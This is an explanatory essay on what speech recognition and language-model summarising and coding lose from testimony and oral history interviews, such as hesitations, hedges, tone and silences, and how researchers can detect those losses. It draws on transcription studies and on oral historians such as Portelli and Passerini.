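# What automated analysis of testimony and interviews loses, and how to detect it

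## How recorded speech becomes a research finding or a piece of evidence

Testimony is a person's own account of what they lived through or witnessed, given to an interviewer, an official or a court. Historians collect it in oral history interviews, social scientists in research interviews, police and asylum officials in questioning, and judges in hearings. Many people who later rely on testimony never listen to it, but read a transcript, a translation, a summary, or a table of how many people mentioned each topic. Until recently, people made all of these by hand. Now speech recognition software often makes the transcript, and a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text, like those behind ChatGPT) summarises it or sorts it under headings.

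Some of this already happens on a large scale. Between October 2025 and mid-September 2026, probation officers in England and Wales used a tool to transcribe and summarise over 1.5 million meetings with the people they supervise, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. All British asylum caseworkers have had a tool for summarising interview transcripts since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group. American police departments are piloting software that drafts reports from body-camera audio, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026). Archives use speech recognition to make old recordings searchable. In Lumivero's *State of AI in Qualitative Research* (2025), 57% of the researchers surveyed use AI regularly or occasionally, though Lumivero sells software for this kind of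 research and its respondents may be keener on AI than most researchers.

### One passage, from the recording to the claim

Take an invented case. A researcher is interviewing a woman who survived a fire at a clothing factory thirty years ago, and asks about the back door. The narrator, as oral historians call the person interviewed, answers:

> "The foreman, um, I think he locked... no. I didn't see him lock it. It was shut. [four seconds of silence] Well, it was usually shut."

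She starts to make an accusation, then takes it back. She then weakens even the plain statement that the door was shut, because "usually" allows that it may have been open that night. Here is one way the passage could become a research finding or a piece of evidence.

| Stage | What the next reader has | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Her voice, over the noise of a fan | Her hand, trying a handle that isn't there, has gone |
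| Verbatim transcript | The words above, with "um" and the silence marked | Her tone has gone |
| Cleaned transcript | "I didn't see him lock it. It was shut. It was usually shut." | The withdrawn accusation, the silence and "well" have gone |
| The same, with one word misheard | "I did see him lock it. It was shut. It was usually shut." | She is now an eyewitness |
| Summary | "The narrator saw the foreman lock the back door." | "Usually" has gone, and her answer is a single firm fact |
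| Code | LOCKED EXITS | The foreman and the narrator have gone |
| Claim | "Eleven of forty survivors described locked exits." | She is one of the eleven |

A verbatim transcript keeps fillers, repetitions and false starts and marks pauses, while a cleaned transcript leaves all of these out to make reading easier. Even a verbatim transcript lacks the speaker's prosody (pitch, loudness, speed and rhythm), which is one reason oral historians have long warned against treating the transcript as the interview.

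The chain can produce the same claim even without the misheard word, the most dramatic step in the table. A perfect cleaned transcript still mentions a foreman, a lock and a shut door, which a summariser could easily combine into "the foreman kept the door locked".

If the speech is translated, more information is lost. Turkish has a verb ending for events that the speaker heard about or worked out afterwards. *Kilitledi* is "he locked it", and *kilitlemiş* is closer to "he locked it, apparently". Translating *kilitlemiş* as "he locked it" produces natural English but makes the narrator sound surer than she was.

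### How the software picks its words

A speech recogniser uses both the sound and statistics about which words tend to follow which, drawn from years' worth of transcribed recordings. Older recognisers kept these in separate parts. For each candidate wording, the program multiplied the probability of the sounds given the words by the probability of the words themselves, and kept the wording with the highest product. Current recognisers, including OpenAI's widely used Whisper, combine both in one network, but *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) explains that the output is still the most probable sequence of words for the sounds. When the narrator pronounces "didn't" clearly, the sound is enough to identify the word. If the fan covers half of it, "did" and "didn't" fit the sound about equally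 well, and the recogniser chooses the more usual phrasing.

Harrington and colleagues ran a version of Whisper on recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, each wearing his own microphone in a quiet room. About 10% of the transcripts' content was wrong. Some errors corrected the speaker's grammar, such as "for long time" becoming "for a long time". Others changed the meaning. When one man broke off twice, in "I don't know- pop culture is-", Whisper produced "I don't know what pop culture is". In another recording, it transcribed "I did look at that" as "I didn't look at that".

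Automatic transcripts often lose hesitations for the same reason. Linguists call fillers such as "um", repeated words, restarts and self-corrections disfluencies. Fillers make up 5–10% of spontaneous speech, and *Beyond WER* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper transcribed only 56% of disfluent words correctly. *WhisperD* (2025), a study of recordings of people with dementia, found that Whisper tends to omit fillers and often merges a filler with the next word, getting that word wrong too.

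The usual score for all this is the word error rate: substituted, deleted and inserted words, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript that a person has made or corrected. It treats every word alike. Harrington and colleagues illustrate the trouble with "I was at home". Change it to "He was at home", "I was home" or "I was not at home", and the word error rate is 25% each time, one error in four words. Only the middle version would leave a police investigation undisturbed. (One US federal case involved a misheard question about a lawyer.)

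A language model also works by probability. It breaks text into tokens, pieces of about four characters in English. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (Salgado, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the program draws one, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. Because of the draw, the same question about the same interview can produce different answers. Susan Halford and Leslie Carr had this happen when they put 14,000 employee comments through chatbots, as they recount in *Qualitative Analysis and Large Language Models*. Carr adds that the company behind a chatbot has already trained it in what a summary should pick out and which subjects to avoid, and the researcher has no control over that. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at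 once, known as its context window. If a researcher exceeds it, the earliest part of the input can drop out without warning.

The probabilities depend on the transcript the model has been given, so a good model mostly follows its source. Its tendency towards likely wording matters most where the source is faint, broken or odd, which in testimony is often where the narrator is struggling. For example, texts about factory fires often mention locked doors but much less often include a witness who starts to say that a door was locked and then decides not to. A model may therefore report such a false start as a statement that the door was locked.

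Language models don't reliably correct the errors that speech recognition introduces. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, added noise to synthetic Korean speech, transcribed it with Whisper and passed the resulting questions to four language models. In one example, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the "first" dynasty. The models differed considerably in overall skill, but each kept nearly the same share of its score with perfect text, about 99% in the lightest noise and 67% in the heaviest. Warning the models in the prompt that the question might contain transcription errors made almost no difference to the larger models and slightly lowered the smaller ones' scores. The percentages don't carry over to interviews, because these were short factual questions read by a synthetic voice. The same problem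 should still occur in interviews, because once "didn't" has been transcribed as "did", nothing in the text indicates the original word.

The remaining step is coding, which means marking passages of an interview with labels from a list so that an analyst can compare or count them. The amount of interpretation involved varies widely. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (Pi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates restating what a passage contains, grouping passages into categories, inferring what a speaker implies, and reading the whole through an outside theory. Applied to the factory passage, these could produce "the door was shut", then LOCKED EXITS, then "she is reluctant to accuse the foreman", then an argument about discipline at work. Each needs more justification than the one before, and researchers are expected to be able to trace any of them back to the words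 that support it. The code LOCKED EXITS fails this test because, in the recording, the woman declines to say that the exits were locked.

### Four ways the account can go wrong

*Omission* is the loss of something the narrator conveyed. It ranges from an "um" to a whole episode. In one of Harrington and colleagues' recordings, the recogniser skipped eleven seconds of speech, around fifty words. Omission also happens in coding. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared human analysts with two language-model set-ups, and 44% of the excerpts the humans chose were missed by both set-ups.

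*Invention* adds something the narrator never conveyed. A recogniser can produce words where there was only noise, and a summary can include an event that appears nowhere in the recording. In the same mental health study, 68 of the models' supposed excerpts were interpretive summaries, not quotations. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, 2026), a review of 42 studies, also reports occasional fabricated quotes.

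*Altered certainty* keeps the event but changes how sure the narrator seems to have been of it. Speakers make a statement less certain with hedges, such as "maybe" or "I think", and with pauses and corrections. Certainty inflation is rewriting that makes a statement sound surer than its source. A summariser can also do the reverse by adding "claimed" or "allegedly" to something the narrator stated flatly, which might harm an asylum seeker more than certainty inflation would.

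Transcription errors are *systematic*, rather than random, if they lean in one direction or affect some speakers more than others. In *State-Space Models in Efficient Whispered and Multi-dialect Speech Recognition* (2025), Whisper's word error rate was nearly twice as high for Singaporean speakers of English as for American speakers, although both groups read the same text in the same conditions. This difference can't be seen in a single transcript, only by comparing transcripts from both groups.

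### Why more interviews do not always help

Some errors average out in a large collection of interviews. Suppose an analyst wants to know how certain the survivors were about the door, on a scale from 0 to 10, and uses a program that misjudges every interview by 2 points, too high as often as too low. Over *n* interviews the errors partly cancel, and the program's average is typically off by about 2/√*n*. That comes to 0.4 points with 25 interviews, 0.2 with 100, and 0.02 with 10,000.

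A second program drops every "I think", which adds 1 point to each certainty score. Its average is 7 instead of 6, whether the study has 25 interviews or 10,000. The larger study is in a way worse off, because its wrong average comes with a tiny margin of error. If the program adds the point only for speakers of one dialect, that group will look one point more certain than everyone else when there is no difference.

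Random errors in yes-or-no coding can bias the total. Suppose 100 of 1,000 survivors described a locked exit, and a program gets one interview in ten wrong, at random, in both directions. It finds 90 of the 100 but also marks 90 of the other 900, so the study reports 180 survivors, or 18%, when the true figure is 10%. False positives outnumber misses because nine times as many survivors didn't describe a locked exit as did. A collection ten times the size would give 18% again.

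### Compared with what?

All of these failures predate machines. Until November 2025, when Kerala's courts had to start using a speech-to-text tool for witness depositions, the presiding judge wrote the deposition down, dictated it, or had a court typist record it, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool*. A witness's "um, I think" would probably have been left out under that system too. Human transcribers tidy grammar, interpreters smooth over hesitation, and two analysts given the same interview will mark different passages. The published transcript of Halford and Carr's talk, which is about language models throughout, has Halford discussing "language norms" at one point. The error may have been made by the speaker, a typist, or a machine.

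So a machine's error count means little without a human comparison. The 44% of excerpts that the models missed would be damning if a second human team had missed 5%, and unremarkable if it had missed 40%. It matters whether a machine loses more than competent people do, or loses different things, and whether anyone would notice.

A typist who can't make out a phrase can write "[inaudible]". Harrington and colleagues found 69 stretches of speech that they could not make out themselves; the recogniser supplied words for 57 of them and left out the other 12 without marking a gap. Of all the substitutions in the study, 26.5% made sense in context and sounded similar to the recording but changed the meaning. Three linguists who checked the draft against the audio missed several errors in their first rounds, which they attributed partly to priming, the tendency to hear a phrase after reading it.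 Because they made their reference transcript by correcting the machine's draft, the true error rate may be somewhat above 10%.

Scale also matters, because one recogniser used for a million interviews repeats the same kinds of error across them. A hundred typists have different bad habits, so their errors partly cancel out.

Checking AI output against the source data is the obvious safeguard, and 61% of the researchers in Lumivero's survey do this themselves. But the person who gave an account is usually best placed to notice that it has been distorted. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that claimants in the British asylum system can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary made from it. Norris, the minister responsible at the time, told Parliament that caseworkers must still read all the evidence (*Asylum*,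 2026). A caseworker who does so can catch a bad summary, but one who has read the summary first may be primed in much the same way as the linguists were.

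## Listing what the voice carries that a transcript omits

What counts as a loss depends on the analyst's question, so the analyst has to settle that before checking the transcript. A fire investigator reading the factory interview wants to know whether someone locked the door, so "didn't see" and "usually" matter most. A historian may care more about why, thirty years later, the narrator starts to accuse the foreman and stops, so the four seconds of silence may matter more than the sentence before them.

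Oral historians have argued since the 1970s about which features of speech a transcript should keep, at first with typists and editors in mind. They base most of their claims on close listening to particular interviews and hardly any on experiments. Their work is therefore better evidence of what a pause or a change of tone can mean than of how often it has that meaning.

### Tone, pauses and speed

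The fullest list comes from Alessandro Portelli's *The Peculiarities of Oral History* (1981). Portelli, an Italian oral historian, noticed that his colleagues agreed the tape was the real document but worked from transcripts. He compared this to reviewing paintings from reproductions.

He argues that writing breaks language into segments such as letters, syllables, words and phrases. Some features of speech that carry meaning span many segments and have no letter of their own. Intonation is the clearest case, because it can give the same statement contradictory meanings, and a transcriber can only describe it roughly. If the factory narrator said of the foreman, "Oh, he looked after us," in a sarcastic tone, the remark would be an accusation, but it would read as a compliment in the transcript.

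Stress can change what a sentence implies. Suppose a witness says "I didn't see him lock it". If she stresses *I*, perhaps somebody else saw. If she stresses *see*, perhaps she heard the key. Stress on *him* points to another man, and if she stresses *lock*, perhaps he did something else to the door. An investigator would follow up each of these differently, but they look identical in a transcript without stress marks.

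A transcriber also has to add punctuation to make the text readable. It follows the rules of grammar, which Portelli says hardly ever match where people pause. "I didn't see him lock it. It was shut" gives two separate facts. With a semicolon instead of the first full stop, the second half starts to look like the reason for the first, as if she couldn't have seen him lock the door because it was already shut. A transcriber who chooses the semicolon has interpreted her answer, probably without noticing.

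Portelli thinks the pattern of pauses also has meaning. Pauses in regular, grammatical places make speech sound like an explanation, irregular ones bring out the emotion, and a heavy, almost metrical beat recalls epic storytelling. In most interviews narrators switch between these rhythms, and he takes the switches as signs that their attitude to the story has changed.

Portelli is more cautious about speed. A narrator who slows down may be emphasising a point or finding it difficult. One who speeds up may want to get past something, or may just know the story well. Portelli says there are no basic rules for telling these apart, and that the listener has to consider speed together with rhythm. A program can measure words per second, but an analyst who uses that measurement to label the slow passages "reluctant" is guessing.

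Portelli cares about these features because they carry much of the emotion in an account, including attitudes that a narrator can't or won't put into words. Without them, everybody sounds calm and detached. He also claims that working-class narrators tend to have a smaller vocabulary than middle-class ones but a wider range of tone, volume and intonation. If he is right, even a transcript with every word correct loses more of what working-class narrators express, and word error rate would not measure the difference. Portelli gives no measurements, and the claim about vocabulary is a sweeping generalisation. A project could test the idea on its own interviews by having one set of people rate the narrators' feelings from the audio and another from the text, then checking whether the gap between the ratings is larger for some groups of narrators.

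Readers don't always miss as much as this suggests. In an interview with OUPblog, the Australian oral historian Anisa Puri presents an edited extract from Kathleen Golder, who emigrated from London to Queensland in 1953. The shipping line didn't like passengers to bring new babies, so Golder hid her two-week-old son in a bag and stood on deck in the rain, crying, as the ship moved down the Thames estuary. The passage is moving even in print, partly because Golder says that she was crying. Puri uses it to show the difference between reading and hearing, and the e-book she wrote with Alistair Thomson links every extract to its audio. A reader can't tell from the text how Golder felt as she told the story nearly sixty years later, or whether she told the part about the bag with a laugh or a catch in the throat.

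### What tidying does to the words

Some losses come from editing and have little to do with sound. Raphael Samuel, a British social historian, described them in "Perils of the Transcript" (1972; reprinted by the Oral History Society in *The Voice of History*, 2019). An editor begins by cutting pauses and repetitions, which can upset the balance of what someone said. The editor may then turn the speech into grammatical sentences, drop whatever seems irrelevant, and bring together remarks from different parts of the interview. In the worst cases, the editor joins the pieces with words the speaker never used.

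Samuel compares two books about Suffolk villages. In Ronald Blythe's *Akenfield*, an old farm worker describes his childhood home before 1914: seven children, ten shillings a week, a brick floor, one rug made of scraps. Each sentence states a fact, without dialect or digression, and Samuel suspects that a few phrases, including "was thought a luxury" (of skimmed milk), are really Blythe's. In George Ewart Evans's *Where Beards Wag All*, another old man compares the children of his day to potatoes planted in clay, and today's well-fed children to potatoes planted in manure. He repeats himself, asks questions, quotes himself, and moves from breakfast to bone marrow. "Children eat better than they used to" would be a fair summary of the passage, but it would leave out almost everything about the man himself.

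The comparison is uncontrolled. Samuel judged from the printed page and doesn't report hearing either recording. The two speakers may have talked differently, and Samuel admits choosing a particularly bad passage of Blythe's. Evans also edited his speaker's words. Samuel thinks Evans probably cut some hesitations, and points out that he used italics for unexpected stress and a few phonetic spellings for the accent. A lightly edited transcript that italicizes unexpected stress may therefore preserve more of the speaker than a complete one that doesn't.

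Samuel asks historians to keep the speaker's own order, leave unfinished sentences unfinished, and mark every cut. Portelli gives another reason to respect an account's order and proportions. Narrators can cover ten years in a sentence and then spend twenty minutes on one afternoon. They may dwell on a harmless episode to draw attention to it or to distract from something more delicate. A full transcript keeps these proportions even without the voice, but a summary that gives each topic a line or two loses them.

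An editor, or a recogniser trained mostly on standard speech, may also replace dialect with standard language. Portelli describes a Communist Party activist in Rome who talked about his family and neighbourhood mainly in dialect but switched briefly to standard Italian whenever he reaffirmed his loyalty to the party line. Portelli concludes that the man accepted the line but still felt it was foreign to his own experience. A transcriber who put the whole interview into standard Italian would keep his declarations of loyalty but remove the evidence that the line felt foreign to him. Portelli thinks that standard language in a dialect story can also show a speaker gaining command of a more educated way of talking, often through politics.

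Editors of oral history books often remove the interviewer's questions as well. Portelli objects that this makes it look as if the narrator would say the same thing to anyone. In the factory interview, the researcher asked about the back door. Without the question, the narrator appears to have brought up the door herself, which makes the door seem more important to her than it may have been.

### Mistakes and silences

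Portelli's best-known example is a mistake by interviewees that a transcript preserves. In 1949, police killed a worker at a peace demonstration in the steel town of Terni. Over half of the workers interviewed there said the killing happened in 1953, during the street fighting that followed mass layoffs at the steelworks.

Portelli is sure of the real date and wants to know why so many people made the same mistake. If they had merely forgotten the year, one would expect their answers to fall on both sides of it. Instead, they settled on the year of the layoffs. He concludes that the workers remembered the postwar years as one continuous struggle, with their dead comrade as its symbol. An analyst needs to correct a machine's systematic errors, but a systematic error among narrators may be the most interesting thing in the collection.

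A more mundane explanation is that people run two dramatic local events together and then repeat one another's versions. Portelli's evidence doesn't exclude this, and a count of wrong dates can't prove what the dead man symbolised. But in a second case, a sick, elderly former leader of the Terni Communists told Portelli, as fact, that he had nearly overturned the party's postwar policy of alliance with bourgeois parties. He had not, but a different person in another part of the country told the same story, so it is hard to dismiss as one man's confusion.

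Portelli's claim that there are no "false" oral sources applies only to accounts that a historian has already checked in the ordinary way. Historians needed an independent record of the killing to know that 1953 was wrong, and many interviews to see that the mistake was common. The American historian Michael Frisch had made a similar argument in 1972. As Perks and Thomson (1998) explain in *The oral history reader*, he wanted historians to study memory itself, not just use it to find out what happened. A summary that changed 1953 to 1949 would be more accurate about the event but would remove the evidence about memory.

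The psychoanalyst Dori Laub described a related case in *Testimony* (1992), written with Shoshana Felman. In a videotaped interview for a Holocaust archive at Yale, a woman who had been almost whispering became suddenly intense when she recalled the prisoners' uprising at Auschwitz and four chimneys exploding. Historians objected that only one chimney had blown up, and worried that an inaccurate account would help Holocaust deniers. Laub thought she had witnessed and was conveying the fact that prisoners had revolted at all, in a place where revolt seemed unimaginable. He was impressed partly by the change in her manner, which a transcript would hide. His reading is harder to test than Portelli's, because one witness can't show a pattern. Lawrence Langer, a literary scholar who studied testimonies from the same archive for *Holocaust Testimonies* (1991), argued that written memoirs tend to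 give such experiences a literary order. On video, witnesses break off, lose track of what they were saying and contradict themselves, and he considered that disorder part of the testimony.

A silence about a whole subject is harder to find than a mistake. Luisa Passerini encountered such silences in the 1970s when she studied how workers in Turin had lived under Mussolini. Her 1979 article, which Perks and Thomson reprint in shortened form, draws on about 100 hours of interviews with some 60 people. She first let them tell their lives freely, then asked general questions. She hoped to learn whether they had accepted or opposed the regime, but many replied with jokes or didn't mention the regime at all.

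Some interviewees told their life stories with only a passing reference to fascism. One woman brought it up because her boyfriend was in a prison for teenagers and she could meet him when the boys came out for their compulsory drill. Others were well aware of politics but left out everything between the early 1920s and the Second World War. Beppino, a worker at the Lancia car factory, described fascists waiting outside to beat people up, and a colleague who kept a gun in a drawer near him. "In any case we went on like this," he said, and his next sentence was about the start of the wartime bombing. At least fifteen years are missing between those sentences. Nothing on the page marks the gap, so a reader who doesn't know the dates will miss it.

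Passerini calls this self-censorship and sees it as a "scar" marking the years that the regime had violently taken out of people's lives. She may be right, but she says her sample wasn't fully representative, and she didn't think one explanation covered everything. She came to suspect that she had caused some of the puzzling answers herself by wording her questions as if people must have been either for the regime or against it. Portelli found a more practical reason for silence. Several of his narrators clearly remembered actions close to sabotage but avoided talking about them because their politics or their party's line had changed since.

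People can also talk at length and still leave a subject out. Grama, in *The Other Side of Memory*, an essay on forgetting and oral history that draws on Passerini, points out that people may cover what they omit with a comfortable, widely accepted version of the past. An analyst therefore can't find silences by looking for short answers. A keyword search doesn't help much either, and a language model that codes passages has no passage to mark. A grid is more useful, with the narrators down the side and the years or expected subjects across the top. For each empty cell, the analyst can go back to the interview and check whether anyone asked about that year or subject.

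### The case for leaving things out

A transcript need not contain everything, and some archives leave things out on purpose. *Transcribing Policy*, from the International Association of Sound and Audiovisual Archives (IASA), describes a department that regards the recording as the primary document. The department's transcripts contain the facts of an interview but omit many habits of speech, and it directs anyone who needs those to the recording. IASA also advises archives to give their typists detailed written rules, so that historians make the important decisions. With an automatic transcript, the software's developers have already made many of those decisions, including whether to keep "um".

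According to IASA's *Transcribing*, people read about three times as fast as they listen. It calls this convenience the transcript's only major advantage and a sufficient reason to make one. At that rate, a thousand two-hour interviews that would take a working year to hear can be read in about four months. Searching the text for a name takes seconds.

This division of labour depends on people going to the recording, and Frisch believed that they mostly don't. Mitchell Edwards, writing about a student oral history project, repeats Frisch's complaints that the neglect of sound is oral history's "deep dark secret" and that transcription causes a "flattening of meaning". For Frisch, meaning is also in the setting, the gestures and the body language, so even an audio recording loses some of it. Capturing the factory narrator's hand as it reached for a door handle, for example, would require video.

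Portelli thought it largely a waste of effort to respond by adding more and more symbols to the transcript. He argued that the most literal translation is rarely the best one, and that a faithful transcript, like a faithful translation, always requires some invention. Elinor Ochs, a linguist who studied small children's talk, had reached a similar conclusion from a different direction in "Transcription as Theory" (1979). She argued that interaction is too complex to write down completely, so what transcribers include depends on what they think is going on. Her article covers actions as well as words, and talk-in-interaction's *Transcription as theory* (2008) recommends it for its advice on layout and symbols. If a transcript is set out like a play, readers will tend to take each line as a reply to the one above, but small children often aren't replying. Ochs also warned that too much detail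 makes a transcript hard to follow.

Jane Edwards, a specialist in transcribing and coding speech, agrees that every transcript is selective. Even calling a pause "short" requires deciding how long a short pause is. She adds that a transcript whose features suit the research question helps people find patterns that irrelevant detail would hide, while a poor choice of features can mislead them. Someone studying reluctance to accuse the foreman needs timed pauses, but those pauses are clutter for someone counting how often survivors mention the back door.

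The idea that all transcription is interpretation can also become an excuse for errors. Martyn Hammersley, in *Reproducing or Constructing*, accepts that transcribers make many decisions but insists that they are still trying to capture something that exists independently of them. The factory narrator said "didn't", so a transcript with "did" is wrong, whatever the transcriber believes about transcription.

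Transcribing an interview by hand makes the transcriber listen closely, and reading a finished transcript can't replace that. A reader who commented on the OUPblog interview has students transcribe an archived recording, and finds that they hear much more in it because they have to slow down and repeat passages. The same reader learned to listen by transcribing interviews, and discovered how much had gone unheard at first. This is one teacher's experience, but it suggests that analysts who use automatic transcription may never spend those hours listening to the voice. A project could regain some of that close listening by having its analysts transcribe a few interviews themselves before they use automatic transcripts for the rest.

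### A list to start from

Researchers can start with the features below, drop those their question doesn't need, and add their own. The readings of speed, dialect, silence and error follow Portelli and Passerini, and the others are everyday examples. Every feature has at least two possible meanings, so it is safer to record "four-second pause" than "reluctance", and to argue for the reluctance separately. The recording will leave some uncertainties unresolved. If the narrator is alive and willing, a second interview may settle more of them than another hour of listening, because the narrator can answer questions.

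| Feature | One possible meaning | Another possible meaning | Where to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The narrator is searching for a word or a date | The narrator is upset, or is deciding whether to go on | Recording, or a transcript with timed pauses |
| Change of speed | Emphasis (slower) or familiarity (faster) | Difficulty (slower) or a wish to get past the subject (faster) | Recording; word timings give the speed but not the reason |
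| Pitch | A sincere statement | Sarcasm, or a question | Recording; a transcriber's note gives only a rough idea |
| Laughter or crying | Amusement, or grief | Embarrassment, or relief | Recording, preferably video; a note in the transcript shows where to listen |
| Self-correction | Care to be accurate | Second thoughts about accusing someone | Verbatim transcript, checked against the recording |
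| Dialect | Personal involvement in the episode | A set phrase or story that the community shares | Recording, or a transcript that keeps dialect words and marks switches |
| Silence on a subject | The subject is painful, or risky to discuss | Nobody asked, or it mattered little to the narrator | The interviewer's questions, a grid of subjects across interviews, a second interview |
| Factual error | A slip of memory, or a mishearing by the recogniser | A shared way of making sense of the past | Recording first, then independent records and other interviews |

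## Choosing a transcription style and finding the hesitation it removed

The factory narrator's "um", her withdrawn accusation and her four seconds of silence are all on the recording, and a patient typist could transcribe them all. Whether an automatic transcript includes them depends on its style, verbatim or cleaned. Most people who upload a recording never choose a style, so they get the software's default, which differs between companies and sometimes between versions of the same product.

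### Why recognisers leave hesitation out

Developers train a speech recogniser on recordings paired with existing transcripts. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* that most of the large online collections contain edited, fluent text. Whoever subtitled a lecture, for example, probably left out the "um"s. From thousands of hours of such pairs, the recogniser learns to leave them out too. Speech researchers call the result "intended" transcription, because it gives what the speaker presumably meant to say.

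Some of the training transcripts are verbatim, though, and they aren't labelled as such. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, trained copies of Whisper on different mixtures of the two styles. When between about 15% and 85% of the transcripts were verbatim, the model wrote down some hesitations and dropped others, and the user couldn't control which. They also had the ordinary Whisper produce ten candidate transcripts for each clip of disfluent meeting speech. The two most different candidates typically differed by about 15% of their characters, while for audiobook readings the typical difference was zero. So a transcript that includes a few "um"s may still have left out others.

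A speech recogniser may well have detected the fillers it leaves out. In *UMAI*, Kim (2026) examined the internal calculations of Qwen3-ASR, a recent open recogniser, at 559 points where someone in a recorded meeting had said "uh" or "um". The recogniser usually ranked the word spoken after the filler as the most probable next output, and the filler second or third. In some middle layers, the filler ranked above that word at most of these points, but later layers reversed the order. In a separate set of meetings, Qwen3-ASR transcribed only 6.6% of the fillers.

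Kim built a program that reads these internal values and inserts the missing fillers without changing any other word. This raised the share to 74.0%, and about 93% of the fillers in the resulting transcripts were real. The approach didn't work for other disfluencies. When a speaker broke off in the middle of a word, Qwen3-ASR had already turned the fragment into a complete word, such as "probably", and it collapsed repeated words into one. Kim's program might therefore restore the factory narrator's "um", but it would be little help if the recogniser had dropped "I think he locked... no".

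Speech recognisers don't always remove hesitations either. *Mind the Pause* (2026) reports that in Bengali, Hindi and Marathi, both Whisper and a recogniser built for Indian languages often keep fillers, repetitions and broken-off words. Most of the other evidence below concerns English or German and may not apply to other languages.

### What the available options keep

The easiest way to keep hesitations in a transcript is to change a setting. Deepgram's software removes "uh" and "um" unless the customer asks for them, according to its documentation page *filler words*. AssemblyAI's *include filler words* lists one model that keeps fillers by default and three that remove them. If an archive left the setting alone but switched halfway through a project from a model that removes fillers to the one that keeps them, later narrators would seem to hesitate more than earlier ones.

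An older version of AssemblyAI's documentation lists the words removed by default, including "mhm" and "uh-huh", which can be the whole answer in an interview. If the researcher asks "Did the foreman have a key?" and the narrator replies "Uh-huh", a cleaned transcript could contain the question but no reply.

McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, tested what such settings do. Twenty-two learners of English had each told a picture story about two people who pick up the wrong suitcases. In 26 minutes of speech there were 157 fillers, 40 immediate repetitions ("the the") and 54 revisions, in which the speaker started to say something and then rephrased it. These are the results with each system set, or in Whisper's case prompted, to keep disfluencies:

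| System | Fillers written, as a share of those spoken | Repetitions kept | Accuracy within revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-2 | 98.7% | 22.5% | 60.8% |
| RevAI V2 | 96.8% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Speechmatics Ursa 2 | 84.1% | 65.0% | 77.4% |
| Deepgram Nova-2 | 71.3% | 77.5% | 80.9% |
| Whisper large-v3, with a prompt | 40.8% | 62.5% | 80.5% |

AssemblyAI's "disfluencies" setting brought back nearly all the fillers but under a quarter of the repetitions. The filler column also overstates accuracy. It compares totals, so an invented "um" can offset a missed one, and in some recordings the software wrote up to two and a half times as many fillers as the speaker had produced. The table is better evidence that a system can do well on one kind of disfluency and badly on another than a guide to which product to buy, since these companies have released newer models.

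Whisper has no such setting. Without a prompt, it transcribed 2.5% of the fillers. McGuire then tried prompts, which are short texts for Whisper to imitate, but several made it add sentences that nobody had spoken. The best prompt listed a few words from the story, followed by "um uh". McGuire chose it by its results on these same recordings, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

Default Whisper also removed what speakers said before correcting themselves. One learner described "the many cars uh not not so many cars" on the road, and the transcript had only "not so many cars". This matters little in a story about suitcases, but in the factory interview the same edit would remove the accusation that the narrator began and took back.

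Another option is a model trained to transcribe verbatim. The best known is CrisperWhisper (Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag, 2024), a version of Whisper trained further on English meetings and podcast clips whose transcripts kept the fillers. The extra training lowered its word error rate on a set of meetings with verbatim reference transcripts from 16.8% to 9.7%. Harrington and colleagues used CrisperWhisper to transcribe the thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) went back to those recordings and found that the model had correctly transcribed 93% of the filled pauses ("uh" and "um") and 73–78% of repeated or interrupted phrases, but only 30–56% of repeated or broken-off words.

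The 93% doesn't carry over to other recordings. *InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026) used CrisperWhisper to draft transcripts of 27 German survey interviews, which people then corrected against the audio. The correctors added about four in five of the filled pauses in the final transcripts. The two studies differ in language, equipment and what counts as a filled pause, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most. Language is an obvious candidate, because CrisperWhisper's extra verbatim training was all in English.

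The most promising option is to tell the model explicitly which style to use. Wagner and colleagues (2026) trained Whisper on pairs of transcripts of the same audio, one verbatim and one cleaned. Tags before each transcript marked which kind it was, and users of the trained model choose a style by supplying its tags. The table gives F1 scores for detecting disfluencies of all kinds. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system misses disfluencies or adds false ones.

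| Recogniser | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Canary, from NVIDIA | 19.9 | 10.5 |
| CrisperWhisper | 73.2 | 60.0 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 85.8 | 44.5 |
| Reverb, from Rev | 86.3 | English only |
| New model, without tags | 80.7 | 60.1 |
| New model, with tags | 90.7 | 93.8 |

The new model was not trained on any German verbatim transcripts. In a separate test, Wagner and colleagues trained only the newly added tokens, including the tags, and left the rest of Whisper unchanged. This raised the German score from about 10 to 79. Like Kim's results, this suggests that ordinary recognisers can already detect much of the hesitation and mainly lack an instruction to write it down.

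These test recordings were easier than real interviews. The English set is one person reading conversational transcripts aloud, and the German set is sentences the researchers recorded with planned disfluencies. Kim also ran Qwen3-ASR on the English recordings, where it transcribed 22.9% of the fillers, compared with 6.6% in real meetings. Schrottenbacher and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper 2, a newer model from the same group with separate verbatim and cleaned modes, on the German survey interviews. In verbatim mode it kept 64–78% of filled pauses, while no other system kept more than 30%.

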